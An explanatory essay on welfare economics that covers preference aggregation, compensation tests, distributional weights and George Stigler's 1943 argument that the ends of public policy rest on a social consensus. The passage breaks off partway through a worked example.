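# Whether individual preferences can yield one social objective, and Stigler's argument that the ends of policy are collective

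## Ends, preferences and what a social objective would be

A social objective is one ranking or score of outcomes that a society, a planner or a machine is to pursue. Governments need something like this whenever they choose between projects that different citizens want. Welfare economists, who study whether one state of affairs is better for people than another, have tried several ways to supply it. The natural starting point is citizens' own preferences, which might be combined into a single ranking for everybody. In 1943 the American economist George Stigler argued that no such technique can supply the ends of public policy, because those ends are collective and rest on a consensus among a society's members, not on a sum of their tastes.

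### Ends and means

An end is something a person wants for its own sake, and a means is whatever helps to get it. Lionel Robbins, who taught at the London School of Economics, used this distinction to define economics in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). Most English-speaking economists at the time defined their subject as the study of the causes of material welfare. Robbins disagreed because a theory of wages has to cover orchestra players, whose work he thought did not contribute to material welfare, as well as sewage collectors. He defined economics as "the science which studies human behaviour as a relationship between ends and scarce means" that have alternative uses, a definition economists still quote.

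That definition does not restrict what the ends may be. Robbins imagined a community of pleasure-seekers won over by a preacher like Savonarola, the ascetic of Renaissance Florence. The rent of vineyards falls, the rent of quarries for church masonry rises, and an economist explains both changes with the same tools that explained the earlier prices. The economist takes the community's new ends as given, just as he took the old ones.

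Robbins also used the example of Robinson Crusoe, who has a limited stock of wood. If Crusoe wants the wood only for a fire, he needs to know only how to make fires. Robbins called this a problem of technique, which has one end and many possible means. If Crusoe also wants a fence, knowing how to make fires and fences is not enough to decide how much wood to use for each. He must also weigh warmth against a secure garden, which he can do because both values are his own. This is a problem of economy, which has many ends as well as many means.

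### A town with money for one project

Now take a town that can fund a clinic, a park or a road, and only one of them. Three residents have views.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | clinic | park | road |
| Ben | park | road | clinic |
| Cy | road | clinic | park |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Ana prefers the clinic to the park". A preference ordering is one person's ranking of all the options, complete and without cycles. It is complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It has no cycles if, for example, a person who ranks the clinic above the park and the park above the road does not also rank the road above the clinic. Completeness is an idealisation, since according to the encyclopedia people in many everyday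 cases neither have complete preferences nor need them. Ana, for example, might know that she wants the clinic without ever having compared the park with the road.

The three rows of the table make up a profile, which lists each person's preference ordering. Without ties, there are six ways to rank three options, so three residents have 216 possible profiles. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns every profile into a social ordering, a ranking for the whole town. Le Breton and Weymark, in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, call such a rule a social welfare function, but economists also use that name for something quite different, so "aggregation rule" is the safer term. The pattern in the table is standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* opens with the same three rankings, using letters for the options, to show why a social ordering is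 hard to obtain.

No project is best for everyone, since each is the first choice of exactly one resident. A more modest standard is the Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, by their own preferences. Anyone who accepts that people's preferences should count at all will find it hard to object to such a change, and it requires no weighing of one person against another. But none of the six possible switches between the projects is a Pareto improvement, because each makes someone worse off.

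| Switch | Who prefers the new project | Who prefers the old one |
|---|---|---|
| clinic to park | Ben | Ana, Cy |
| park to clinic | Ana, Cy | Ben |
| park to road | Cy | Ana, Ben |
| road to park | Ana, Ben | Cy |
| road to clinic | Ana | Ben, Cy |
| clinic to road | Ben, Cy | Ana |

So the Pareto standard does not rank any of the three projects above another. It could still rule out doing nothing. If all three residents would rather have any of the projects than leave the money in the bank, funding any of them is a Pareto improvement. Majority voting does not settle the choice among the projects either, since the table shows that each project loses to one of the others in a pairwise vote.

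### What numbers can add

A ranking of first, second and third choices doesn't show how strongly people hold their preferences, so it would miss the difference if Ana were desperate for the clinic while Ben and Cy hardly cared. Economists therefore often write preferences as numbers, called utilities. What they can infer from these numbers depends on what the numbers represent.

Ordinal utility numbers show only the order in which a person ranks options. If each resident's first choice gets 3, the second 2 and the third 1, every project totals six. But 10, 2 and 1 represent Ana's ordering equally well, and with those numbers the clinic scores thirteen while each of its rivals scores six. The clinic wins only because different numbers were chosen, since Ana's preferences haven't changed. According to *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022), Kenneth Arrow and Paul Samuelson, the two economists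 who shaped the modern problem, early on basically viewed a preference ordering as the most one could elicit from an individual.

With cardinal utility, the differences between options are meaningful as well as their order, so one gain can count as larger than another for the same person. One way to measure it is with gambles. If Ana is indifferent between the park for certain and a coin toss between the clinic and the road, then on the usual theory of choice under risk, the park is halfway between the other two on her scale. The zero and the unit of the scale are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If *u* represents Ana's utility, then so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*.

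Because of that freedom, the option with the highest total utility can depend on the scales chosen. Suppose 3, 2 and 1 are now cardinal utilities for all three residents. Multiplying Ana's by ten leaves the information about her preferences unchanged, but gives the clinic the highest total, 33. Multiplying Cy's by ten instead gives the road the highest total, also 33. To choose between the two sums, someone must decide how a unit on Ana's scale compares with a unit on Cy's. This is an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person's gain, loss or level of well-being is larger than another's.

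### Robbins on what science can settle

Robbins denied that such a judgment could be a scientific finding. If two observers disagree about whether Ana prefers the clinic to the park, they can ask her, or watch what she does when she has the choice. But if they disagree about whether the clinic would give Ana more satisfaction than the road would give Cy, asking does not help, because Ana and Cy may each sincerely claim the larger gain, and neither can look into the other's mind to check. Robbins admitted that people make these comparisons every day, and that Western democracies assume, when they set taxes, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. He regarded this assumption as a convention, perhaps a convenient one. He was arguing against a popular case for redistribution, which held that an extra pound means less to a rich man than to a poor one, so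 moving the pound from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Whether he was right to exclude such comparisons from science has been disputed ever since.

Robbins's more important argument here does not depend on that dispute. Even if satisfaction can be compared between people and a policy is shown to increase the total, he said, it does not follow that anyone ought to carry it out, because whether society has an obligation to increase that total is a separate question. If a perfect instrument showed that the road would produce the most satisfaction in the town, Ana could accept the reading and still reply that the sick have a stronger claim than motorists.

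Where people disagree about ends, he wrote, "it is a case of thy blood or mine—or live and let live". He imagined a committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. He thought they would probably never agree on a report about the ethics of usury, but ought to manage at least a majority report, with Lenin perhaps dissenting, on what happens when the state regulates the rate of discount.

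Robbins's phrase about blood makes ends sound less open to reasoning than his own examples suggest. He thought economics could show people which of their ends are incompatible. For example, a government cannot have both stable prices and stable exchange rates when conditions change at different speeds in different countries, and once its members see this, they have to give something up. Rankings of projects also mix ends with beliefs about means. Ana may put the clinic first because she thinks the road would hardly shorten the drive to the nearest hospital. If she learned that it would halve the journey, she might put the road first while caring just as much about health. Some of the town's disagreement could be resolved in this way, so the three rankings should not be treated as final before anyone has looked into the facts. Any disagreement that remains once the residents agree on the facts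 is about ends, and Robbins offered no science for settling it.

Robbins's view that economics is free of value judgments is now widely though not universally accepted, according to Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*. John Maynard Keynes was an early dissenter. He insisted against Robbins that economics is a moral science and employs value judgments, in a 1938 letter quoted by the philosopher Eric Schliesser in *The Separation of Economics from Virtue*.

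The *Essay* itself raises a different difficulty. Robbins defined ends by looking at individuals, and conceded in a footnote that trouble may arise when people formulate an end collectively, as in public spending. He later gave the example of infectious disease. No resident of a crowded city can secure immunity from an epidemic alone, or simply buy it, because one neighbour's neglect of sanitation endangers everyone. Citizens acting together may also adopt ends that override what they choose as shoppers, such as protecting farms in case of war. Robbins saw nothing irrational in this, provided they knew what they were sacrificing. He also remarked that the same individuals form different preferences as consumers, producers and citizens. If so, it is not obvious whether the profile should include the ranking that suits Ana's own household or the one she would defend at a town meeting.

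### Three questions

Robbins concluded that nothing in economics "relieves us of the obligation to choose". That is enough for Crusoe, who chooses alone. But to speak of a town as "us" is to assume that its people can already choose as one, and the problem was how Ana, Ben and Cy could come to do so. This problem involves at least three separate questions.

A social ordering is easy to compute from the profile if any rule will do. The rule "copy Ana's ranking", for example, turns each of the 216 profiles into a complete ordering without cycles. The task becomes hard when we add that the rule should respond to all the residents on acceptable terms, and those terms have to be specified carefully.

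Whether it would be right to follow the result is an ethical question. Suppose Ben wants the park mainly because it would block the view from Cy's house. A rule may count his preference accurately, but that does not settle whether spite should count. Robbins's point about total satisfaction applies to any other formula too, since the fact that a procedure ranks the park first does not imply that the town ought to build it.

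The right to decide does not depend on judging well. A visiting engineer might work out correctly which project the town should build but have no right to order it, while voters who have every right to choose may choose badly. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow observed that capitalist democracies make social choices through voting and the market, and that elsewhere single individuals or small groups sometimes make them. Robbins thought that the executive of a fully planned economy would have to rely on its own valuations because it would have no market prices for the means of production to guide it. The resulting ordering would therefore be the executive's own.

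People confuse these questions without noticing. Someone who says "the town prefers the clinic" may be reporting a calculation, recommending a project or claiming a mandate. A listener who accepts one of these can easily feel obliged to accept the others.

Stigler, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 1982, published "The New Welfare Economics" in the *American Economic Review* in June 1943. In this five-page article, he doubted that economists could rank policies without value judgments. He held that good policy serves ends on which a society's members agree, and he thought economists might properly study what those ends are.

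## Pareto improvements and compensation tests

Stigler named his article after a programme that was then about five years old. Its members accepted Robbins's view that there is no scientific way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, but they still wanted economists to advise governments, so they looked for a way to judge policies without such comparisons. HET Website's *The Paretian System*, a history of these debates, divides the programme's members into two camps. At Harvard, Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson held that choosing a social optimum requires a value judgment, which they wrote into a function. Nicholas Kaldor, John Hicks and Tibor Scitovsky, whom the history groups under the London School of Economics, hoped to do without a value judgment and devised the compensation tests.

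### Many thermometers

Hicks (1939) explained the programme's purpose in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*. Some of his colleagues held that policy advice always depends on the adviser's values, so a socialist's welfare economics must differ from a liberal's. Hicks admitted that he would have agreed not long before, but called this "rather a dreadful thing to have to accept". He thought economists were less like geologists comparing rocks than archaeologists comparing flint tools, which can be judged by how well they serve the purpose they were made for. An economy also serves purposes, but each person in it has their own set. Hicks compared judging how well it serves them to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles.

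An investigator could replace individuals' preferences with a standard of his own, but Hicks thought that was the way of the prophet and the social reformer. The investigator could instead average people's satisfaction, but an average needs weights, and Hicks saw no reason to choose one set over another, even equal weights. The remaining option was to look for changes that make some people better off and no one worse off, called Pareto improvements after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto.

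Pareto improvements are easy to find when people can trade. Suppose Ana would give up to two loaves of bread for a cheese, and Ben would accept as little as one loaf for a cheese. If Ana gives Ben a loaf and a half for a cheese, both gain. They can keep trading until both value one more cheese at the same number of loaves. After that, no exchange can help one of them without hurting the other. Hicks used the word "optimum" for an economy in which no such improvements remain.

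He added that there are indefinitely many optima, which differ in how they distribute wealth. If Ana owns all the bread and cheese, that is an optimum too, since nobody can help Ben without taking something from her. The Pareto criterion does not rank that position against one in which they share the food.

The Pareto criterion also fails to rank most reforms. Hicks observed that in a market economy any ordinary change of policy alters prices, which helps people on one side of the market and hurts people on the other. Cheaper bread, for example, helps the people who buy it and hurts wheat farmers. Requiring that no one be made worse off therefore rules out nearly everything a government might do, however large the gains or small the losses.

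### The repeal of the Corn Laws

The British Corn Laws restricted grain imports, which kept bread prices and rents high, until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Economists had long considered repeal one of the best policies their subject had recommended. In 1938 the Oxford economist Roy Harrod asked how Robbins could defend it. Landowners had lost and bread buyers had gained, and if nobody can compare the loss with the gain, nobody can call the repeal an improvement. On that view, Harrod wrote, "the economist as an advisor is completely stultified". According to HET Website, Robbins said in 1981 that he would defend the repeal because it extended markets and gave people greater liberty of choice. This defence appeals to an end, as Robbins had always said such arguments eventually do.

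Kaldor offered a different answer in 1939. Suppose, with invented figures, that repeal is worth £10 million a year to people who buy bread and costs landowners £6 million. The government could tax bread buyers £6 million and pay it to the landowners, leaving the landowners as well off as before and the buyers £4 million better off. With that payment, repeal is a Pareto improvement. Kaldor proposed that an economist need only show that such compensation is possible. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, quotes him as saying that whether landowners should in fact receive anything "is a political question", on which an economist has no special standing.

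Under the resulting compensation test, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do so. Hicks adopted the test in the same year. He had first defined a "permitted reorganisation" as one that makes no one worse off. When he turned to real reforms, he redefined it as one that would allow compensation and still show a net advantage. The whole programme depends on this change of definition, because it lets a reform pass even if it leaves some people worse off, provided the winners could compensate them.

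Hicks then applied the test to whether an industry can have too many firms, a question that had divided economists. When a firm closes, its customers lose the chance to buy its product, and its workers and owners lose whatever they earned there above what they could earn elsewhere. The loss is the total compensation these people would need. Under perfect competition nothing offsets it, because the released workers and machines add no more to output elsewhere than they are paid. Where firms have some monopoly power, they may add more than they are paid, and the surplus may exceed the loss. Hicks could thus say when a closure would be efficient without weighing one person's satisfaction against another's.

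Textbooks attach his name to a second version of the test, which does not appear in the 1939 article. As Glick and Lozada (2021) define it in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, a change fails if the losers could bribe the winners to give it up and still be better off than if it went ahead. In the invented figures for the Corn Laws, landowners would offer at most £6 million and bread buyers would want £10 million, so no bargain is possible and repeal passes this version too. The two versions can give different results because Kaldor's compensation would come out of the goods available after the change, while the bribe has to come out of the goods available before it.

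### Scitovsky's reversal

Scitovsky showed in 1941 that this difference can make the test give contradictory results. Two people and two goods are enough to produce the problem. In state A, Ana has two loaves and Ben has one cheese. In state B, Ana has one loaf and Ben has two cheeses. Each prefers one loaf and one cheese to two loaves or two cheeses.

| | Ana has | Ben has |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 2 loaves | 1 cheese |
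| State B | 1 loaf | 2 cheeses |
| State B, after Ben gives Ana a cheese | 1 loaf, 1 cheese | 1 cheese |
| State A, after Ana gives Ben a loaf | 1 loaf | 1 loaf, 1 cheese |

Moving from A to B helps Ben and hurts Ana. But in B, Ben could give Ana one of his cheeses. He would then have one cheese, just as in A, and she would have a loaf and a cheese, which she prefers to her two loaves. B passes the test against A. (If they can cut the cheese, Ben can keep a sliver of it and both of them gain.)

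Suppose the town is in B and someone proposes moving to A. Ana gains and Ben loses. In A, Ana could give Ben one of her loaves, which would leave her with one loaf, just as in B, and leave him with a loaf and a cheese, which he prefers to his two cheeses. So A also passes the test against B. An economist who followed the rule would have to recommend the move and then, once the town had moved, recommend moving back, which Scitovsky called an "absurd result".

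The reversal arises because state A has more bread, state B has more cheese, and how much Ana and Ben value each good depends on who holds what. It can happen even when both of them have consistent preferences. It cannot occur if one state has more of every good, or if there is only one good to share out.

### Stricter tests

Scitovsky proposed requiring both Kaldor's test and the bribe test. Under this double test, a new state is better than the old one only if some redistribution of the new goods would make everybody better off than in the old state, and no redistribution of the old goods would make everybody better off than in the new one. In the example of the loaves and cheeses, the double test avoids the contradiction but leaves the two states unranked.

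William Gorman showed in 1955 that the double test has a worse defect. It can rank one policy above a second and the second above a third, yet fail to rank the first above the third. In the example below, the numbers are ordinal utilities, and each policy allows one redistribution.

| Policy | Ana and Ben as things stand | Ana and Ben after redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 and 4 | 5 and 3 |
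| Q | 4 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
| R | 3 and 1 | 2 and 5 |

P beats Q on the double test because redistribution under P could give Ana 5 and Ben 3, which is better for both than Q's 4 and 2, and no distribution available under Q gives Ben as much as the 4 he gets under P. Q beats R because Q's 4 and 2 is already better for both than R's 3 and 1, and no distribution available under R gives Ana as much as 4. Yet the test does not rank P and R, because each beats the other on Kaldor's test. Redistribution under P could give 5 and 3, which is better for both than R's 3 and 1, and redistribution under R could give 2 and 5, which is better for both than P's 1 and 4. A planner who compares policies in pairs can therefore move from R to Q and then from Q to P, passing the test each time, but cannot move directly from R to P.

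In 1950, Samuelson showed why these problems arise. Both tests compare every distribution people could reach in one state with only the actual distribution in the other. This is arbitrary, as the loaves and cheeses show. Suppose that Ben prefers a cheese to a loaf and that nobody cuts anything up. If the town starts state B with the goods shared out as in the third row of the first table, B passes the double test against A, though it failed when the same loaf and two cheeses were shared out differently.

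Samuelson therefore asked for a comparison of every possible distribution in each state. Economists plot how well off Ana and Ben would be under every way of sharing out a state's goods, with Ana's utility on one axis and Ben's on the other. The outer edge of these points is the state's frontier. On Samuelson's criterion, state B is better than state A only if B's frontier lies entirely outside A's, so that for any distribution in A, some redistribution in B would make everyone better off.

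This criterion produces no reversals or intransitive rankings, but it settles very little. It gives no answer when the frontiers cross, and they will often cross when a policy increases some goods and reduces others. HET Website notes that the criterion also demands a lot of information, since someone has to know how people would fare under every imaginable redistribution, not only the present one. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Samuelson also showed that a rise in real national income, measured at the prices of the new situation, does not establish that the frontier has moved outward.

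Passing a compensation test shows only that everyone could be better off under a policy. If the frontier moves outward while Ben goes hungry, the town still has to decide whether the change is an improvement.

### A pound is a pound

In practice, analysts estimate whether winners could compensate losers by putting a money value on what a change is worth to each person. They usually measure a winner's gain as the most money he could give up after the change and still be as well off as before. If the winners' total gains exceed what the losers would need, they conclude that compensation is possible. Cost-benefit analysis works this way.

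Adding up money measures of gains and losses has a flaw like the one Scitovsky found in the compensation test. In 1974 Robin Boadway considered two efficient ways of dividing the same stock of goods, each with different relative prices. Neither passes the compensation test against the other, because there is nothing extra to share out. Yet the sum of the money measures is positive for a move in either direction. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains that the sum is reliable when relative prices stay the same, which most cost-benefit studies assume. That assumption may be reasonable for a footbridge, but it is less so for the repeal of the Corn Laws, which was meant to make bread cheaper relative to other goods.

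The objection about distribution applies even when the arithmetic is sound. Suppose a drainage scheme is worth £1,000 to a landowner and costs ten labourers £90 each. The scheme passes the test by £100. If the landowner does not compensate the labourers, they are poorer, and the test has treated a £90 loss to a man who may have to skip meals as equal to a £90 gain to a man who may not notice it. Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* says we have no grounds to suppose that a $100 benefit to one person exactly offsets a $100 cost to another.

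The test shows only that the landowner could pay, as a supporter can point out, so it does not show that the scheme is an improvement, which was its purpose. A supporter who recommends the scheme without the payment gives every pound equal weight, whoever holds it. Hicks had rejected averages of satisfaction because equal weights are only one possible set, and the same objection applies to equal weights on pounds.

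The money figures also depend on who has money to begin with. A rich man may offer £1,000 for a better view when a poor man can offer only £50 for a medicine he needs. Glick and Lozada argue that every economic definition of an efficiency improvement is biased in this way towards people who are already wealthy. They direct the argument at American legal scholars who want judges to maximise efficiency, and complain that the field's many textbooks barely hint at problems that specialists in welfare economics have known for decades. Their account of the scholars' political motives is more contentious, but the argument about wealth does not depend on it.

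### Paying thieves not to steal

Stigler's counterexample in the 1943 article concerned theft. Instead of spending a great deal on police, courts, prisons and locks, a society could pay successful thieves as much as they would otherwise have stolen. The thieves would be no worse off, their victims would lose in taxes what they used to lose in burglaries, and the resources that went into locks and prisons would be free for other uses. This is a gain by the standard of the new welfare economics, but almost nobody would vote for it.

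Paying thieves to stop stealing would probably attract new thieves, or at least new claimants, until the scheme cost more than it saved. But that objection depends on the cost of checking claims, and most people would still object if checking were free. They think a thief has no right to the income he would be compensated for losing, and they want a society in which people do not live by stealing. A comparison of gains and losses leaves out both reasons.

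The case also shows that compensation tests assume a starting point, since they judge whether people are worse off by comparison with what they have now. That seems reasonable for a householder's savings but absurd for stolen goods. Landowners under the Corn Laws fall somewhere in between. Part of their rents came from a law that kept out foreign grain, and whether they had a claim to that income was part of the debate in 1846. The tests cannot settle which holdings deserve protection because they take all present holdings as the starting point.

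Levy and Peart (2018), in *Stigler, George Joseph (1911–1991)*, describe Stigler's early work as a "Knightian challenge" to welfare economics. The name refers to the Chicago economist Frank Knight, who asked how economists know the goals of the people they study. The theft example is a challenge of this kind. Stigler was suggesting that the tests measure progress towards a larger national income, but that a society also has other goals, on which its members largely agree.

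### What the defenders said

Kaldor defended his test by pointing to the division of labour built into it. The economist reports that a change would leave enough to compensate everyone, and elected politicians decide whether to make the change and whether to pay. Scitovsky took much the same view in 1951, and HET Website considers it perhaps the best defence available. It protects economists from the charge that they are introducing their own values, but it also means that the test can no longer select a policy. Politicians must still judge whether an uncompensated change is worth having, which involves comparing people. In a later paper on free trade, Glick and Lozada go further, arguing that economists should identify the effects on different groups and leave judgments about welfare and distribution to political debate, in which case an adviser doesn't need to add the effects up.

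Hicks argued in 1941 that if a society adopts every policy that passes the test, someone who loses from one will gain from another, and over the years nearly everybody should come out ahead. This depends on how the losses are distributed. Imagine a hundred policies, each of which gives £3 to one of two people and takes £2 from the other. If a coin toss decides who wins each time, each person can expect to end up £50 ahead, with about a 2 per cent chance of ending up behind. If the same person loses every time, she ends up £200 behind. The Oxford economist Ian Little objected in 1950 that nothing guarantees that the losers will gain from a later policy. Since measuring gains and losses in money favours people who already have money, there is some reason to expect the same people to lose repeatedly.

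The remaining option is to pay the compensation, which turns a possible Pareto improvement into an actual one. Hicks came closer to this position in 1939 than his reputation suggests. He denied that compensation is always due, but wrote that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He advised economists to consider every reform together with some measure of compensation, and to count the cost of that compensation. For example, taxes raised to pay landowners may discourage work elsewhere, and a reform with a small net gain may then no longer be worth making. In practice, winners also seldom want to pay once they have won.

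### Distributional weights

Governments that use cost-benefit analysis can also count a pound for more when it goes to someone poor. A common formula gives a person with income *y* the weight (*m*/*y*)<sup>*e*</sup>, where *m* is a reference income, such as the national median, and *e* measures how quickly an extra pound loses importance as income rises. If *e* is zero, everyone has a weight of one and the result is the ordinary compensation test.

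In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations, to allow weights of this kind, and suggested 1.4 for *e*. Someone with half the reference income then has a weight of about 2.6, and someone with twice the reference income about 0.4. If the labourers and the landowner in the drainage scheme have those incomes, the weighted loss is about £2,375 and the weighted gain about £379, so a scheme that passed by £100 without weights fails by about £2,000. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which calls for a separate description of who gains and who loses, for decision makers to consider alongside efficiency. In Britain, the 2022 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, describes weights based on a value of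 1.3 for *e*.

Economists can estimate *e* from how people behave towards risk or from how steeply a country taxes high incomes. But a person's attitude to risk does not show how much his loss should count against a neighbour's gain, and a tax schedule only reflects earlier governments' decisions on that question. Anyone who sets *e*, whether at 1.4 or at zero, is making the comparison between people that the compensation tests were supposed to avoid.

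## Stigler's argument that the ends of policy are collective

Stigler's 1943 article suggests that values such as the distributional weights an official sets should come from the society the official serves, because its members already agree on the main goals they want it to achieve. An economist could then study those goals as facts about that society, without proving that they are right or adding up individuals' satisfaction.

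Stigler began with a passage from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, in which the philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras know remarkable and difficult but useless things, because they do not look for what is good for people. Schliesser suspects that Stigler had Samuelson in mind. The new welfare economists claimed that they could show policies to be good or bad without value judgments, and Stigler asked in a parenthesis whom they could show this to: "to other economists?"

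His own argument has five steps.

1. To advise on policy, an economist needs some end for the policy to serve.
2. Nobody can prove that an end is the right one, but ends may still be open to scientific discussion.
3. A society holds together only if its members agree on the major ends it should seek.
4. For the purposes of policy, ends are therefore "collective and organized", and it is misleading to treat them as "individual and random".
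5. Economists may therefore study the ends of their own society, as a second discipline alongside economic analysis.

A policy recommendation needs an end, which is easy to miss when the end is popular. An economist who recommends abolishing a tariff because the tariff lowers national income has assumed that national income matters more than whatever the tariff protects. Stigler's case of the paid thieves makes this kind of assumption easier to see. Robbins would have accepted the first step in Stigler's argument, that a recommendation needs an end.

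Robbins might have accepted the second too, up to a point. He had said that science cannot settle a disagreement about ends, which leaves room for studying which ends people have. An anthropologist can record that a people hold cattle sacred, and trace how the belief affects their marriages and law, without deciding whether cattle are sacred. Stigler departed from Robbins in claiming that a society's members must largely agree on ends.

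Stigler wrote that "the primary requisite of a working social system is a consensus on ends". He expected a system to disintegrate, "probably with violence", if a large share of the population actively disagreed with those ends, and especially if they thought the system unfair. He called this "almost axiomatic in modern social theory" and quoted the theorist Talcott Parsons.

### Parsons on the randomness of ends

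The Harvard sociologist Parsons complained in *The Structure of Social Action* (1937) that utilitarian thought, in which he included most economics, treats people's ends as random. He meant that the theory doesn't explain how one person's ends relate to another's, so if they fit together, the theorist can only treat it as luck.

Parsons thought this left utilitarians unable to explain why societies are orderly, a problem he traced to Thomas Hobbes. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy each pursue their favourite project by whatever means work best. Ana could bribe the town treasurer to pay for the clinic, and Cy could threaten Ben until he drops the park. Pursuing an end efficiently does not rule out fraud or force, so each of them has to guard against the others, and the town ends up in what Hobbes called a war of all against all. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign strong enough to punish everyone. Parsons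 replied that people who think only of their own immediate ends would have no reason to set up such a sovereign. He explained order instead by arguing that the members of a lasting society share moral values, which limit both what they seek and how they seek it.

In the sentence Stigler quoted, Parsons wrote that "social existence depends to a large extent on a moral consensus of its members". Parsons added that a society which departs too far from this consensus risks extinction, and that liberals with a utilitarian background tend to forget this. Stigler thought Parsons probably had economists in mind. Stigler's son Stephen told Schliesser that his father's copy of the book has three page numbers written inside the back cover and dashes in the margins of three other pages. According to Schliesser, all six pages deal with the common values and ends of a political community.

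### What Stigler took from Knight

The other influence was Frank Knight, under whom Stigler wrote his doctoral dissertation at Chicago, a feat that the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *George Joseph Stigler* calls noteworthy. In "Ethics and the Economic Interpretation" (1922), Knight had argued that economists cannot treat people's wants as fixed facts to build on, because one thing people want is to have better wants. The following year he added that an economy helps form the wants it satisfies. If a town's shops have led its residents to want new cars, high sales of new cars are weak evidence that the town is well arranged.

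This is a good reason to doubt that a sum of present tastes could supply the ends of policy. But it also weakens Stigler's alternative, because schools, churches and newspapers shape a society's shared ends at least as much as shops shape its private tastes. If we can't use tastes to judge the system that produced them, it seems we can't use a consensus either.

Knight also influenced Stigler's choice of problem. Arrow later observed in a footnote that Knight had discussed collective rationality chiefly in terms of its "socio-psychological prerequisites", the attitudes people need before they can act together reasonably. Stigler's article is in this tradition. He asked what must be true of a society before anyone can advise it, whereas Hicks and Kaldor had looked for a test to apply once advice was wanted.

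### Keynes's three studies

Stigler took the name for his second discipline, "applied ethics", from John Neville Keynes, a Cambridge logician and the father of John Maynard Keynes. In *The Scope and Method of Political Economy* (1891), the elder Keynes distinguished three kinds of study that people tended to confuse. This report adds the example of rent control.

| Study | What it concerns | Example: a legal limit on rents |
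|---|---|---|
| Positive economics | What is the case | Whether landlords will build fewer flats |
| Normative economics, or applied ethics | What ought to be the case | Whether cheap rents for present tenants matter more than new flats for later ones |
| The art of economics | Rules for reaching a given end | How to write the limit so that it discourages building least |

Keynes wanted to keep positive economics separate from ethics so that it could make progress. He expected economists to agree about facts long before anyone agreed about how communities ought to be run, and warned that "the intrusion of ethics into economics cannot but multiply and perpetuate sources of disagreement". His older colleague Henry Sidgwick had been more hopeful that ethics could become systematic, but Keynes thought conflicting ideals or different views of what is possible might prevent agreement.

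Stigler therefore took the label "applied ethics" from Keynes, who kept ethics out of economics because people disagree about it, and gave it to a discipline that depends on agreement about it. Keynes's applied ethics concerns what ought to be. Stigler described his as "the determination of the ends of his society", which could mean either finding out what those ends are or deciding what they should be. Finding out which ends Americans share is a factual inquiry, which belongs in the first row of Keynes's table. Deciding their ends would require an authority that Stigler nowhere claimed for economists. A footnote in the article favours the factual reading, because it says that an economist may become a reformer and depart from the social consensus, but that he then stops being a scientist.

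Stigler contrasted collective ends with random ones. He thought the ends of policy come from agreement among a society's members, and that no calculation over their tastes can replace that agreement. Describing these ends as "political rather than technical" is fair to that extent, but it can mislead. "Political" suggests parties, votes and bargains, which in Stigler's account can work only once a consensus exists. It also suggests that experts should stay out, but Stigler invited them to take part.

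Schliesser calls the criticism "not ultimately political but philosophical". He grants that Stigler may have disliked the direction in which welfare economics was taking policy, but reads the argument as one about assumptions. Pure economics can treat ends as individual and random, since a theory of prices works whatever people want, but an economist who advises a society has to treat its ends as unified and should admit doing so. This reading seems right. Schliesser also reads the article as a warning that the assumption of unified ends is contentious, which is harder to reconcile with Stigler's own words. Stigler thought the consensus was "surely" there and blamed economists for ignoring it.

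### Order without agreement

Even if Stigler was right about how societies break down, his claim supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. He wrote that a society disintegrates if a large share of its people *actively* disagree with its ends. It follows that in a society that has not disintegrated, no large share actively disagrees, but it doesn't follow that most people agree. They may be frightened or resigned, they may never have thought much about those ends, or they may be waiting for somebody else to act first.

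For decades before Stigler wrote, the southern states of the US had kept most of their Black citizens from voting and enforced segregation through law and violence. Those states did not disintegrate, but their survival is not evidence that Black southerners shared the ends their governments pursued.

A defender could fall back on David Hume's observation that even a tyrant who rules his subjects by force has to lead his soldiers by their opinions, because nobody is left to force them. Every lasting order therefore rests on agreement among some group. This is probably true, but it establishes a consensus only among the people who control the means of force. An economist who studied that consensus would learn the ends of a ruling group, and could easily mistake them for the ends of the society.

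Parsons's problem also has a solution that requires less than shared ends. A brewer and a temperance preacher want opposite things for their town, but neither wants to be robbed, and both want courts to enforce contracts. They can follow the same rules for different reasons. Much of the order in a large society may arise this way, and a good part of it may come from habit, since people who have always paid their bus fare seldom ask what it is for.

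Schliesser notes that economists nevertheless came to infer consensus from the absence of civil strife. He adds that strife need not be about major ends, since two generals may fight over a presidency that both would use in much the same way. So the presence or absence of civil strife is not a reliable sign of whether people agree on major ends.

Stigler's premise was easier to believe in 1943 than in most years. Cherrier and Fleury (2014), in *Whose Values?*, describe how virtually every economist in the United States worked on finding means to the government's ends during the Second World War. Stigler himself joined the Statistical Research Group, which applied statistics to military problems. By 1945 public spending had reached 42 per cent of national output. In a country at war, an adviser can take the main end for granted and concentrate on the means, but peacetime governments seldom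 have one end that outweighs the rest.

### Agreement that leaves the choice open

Even if a consensus exists, it may not settle what to do. Suppose the town has money for one project, and Ana, Ben and Cy agree completely about which ends it should seek: better health, more green space and easier travel. They also agree that the clinic would serve only health, the park only green space and the road only travel, each to the same degree. But they differ in how much weight they give each end.

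| | Health | Green space | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Cy | 2 | 1 | 3 |

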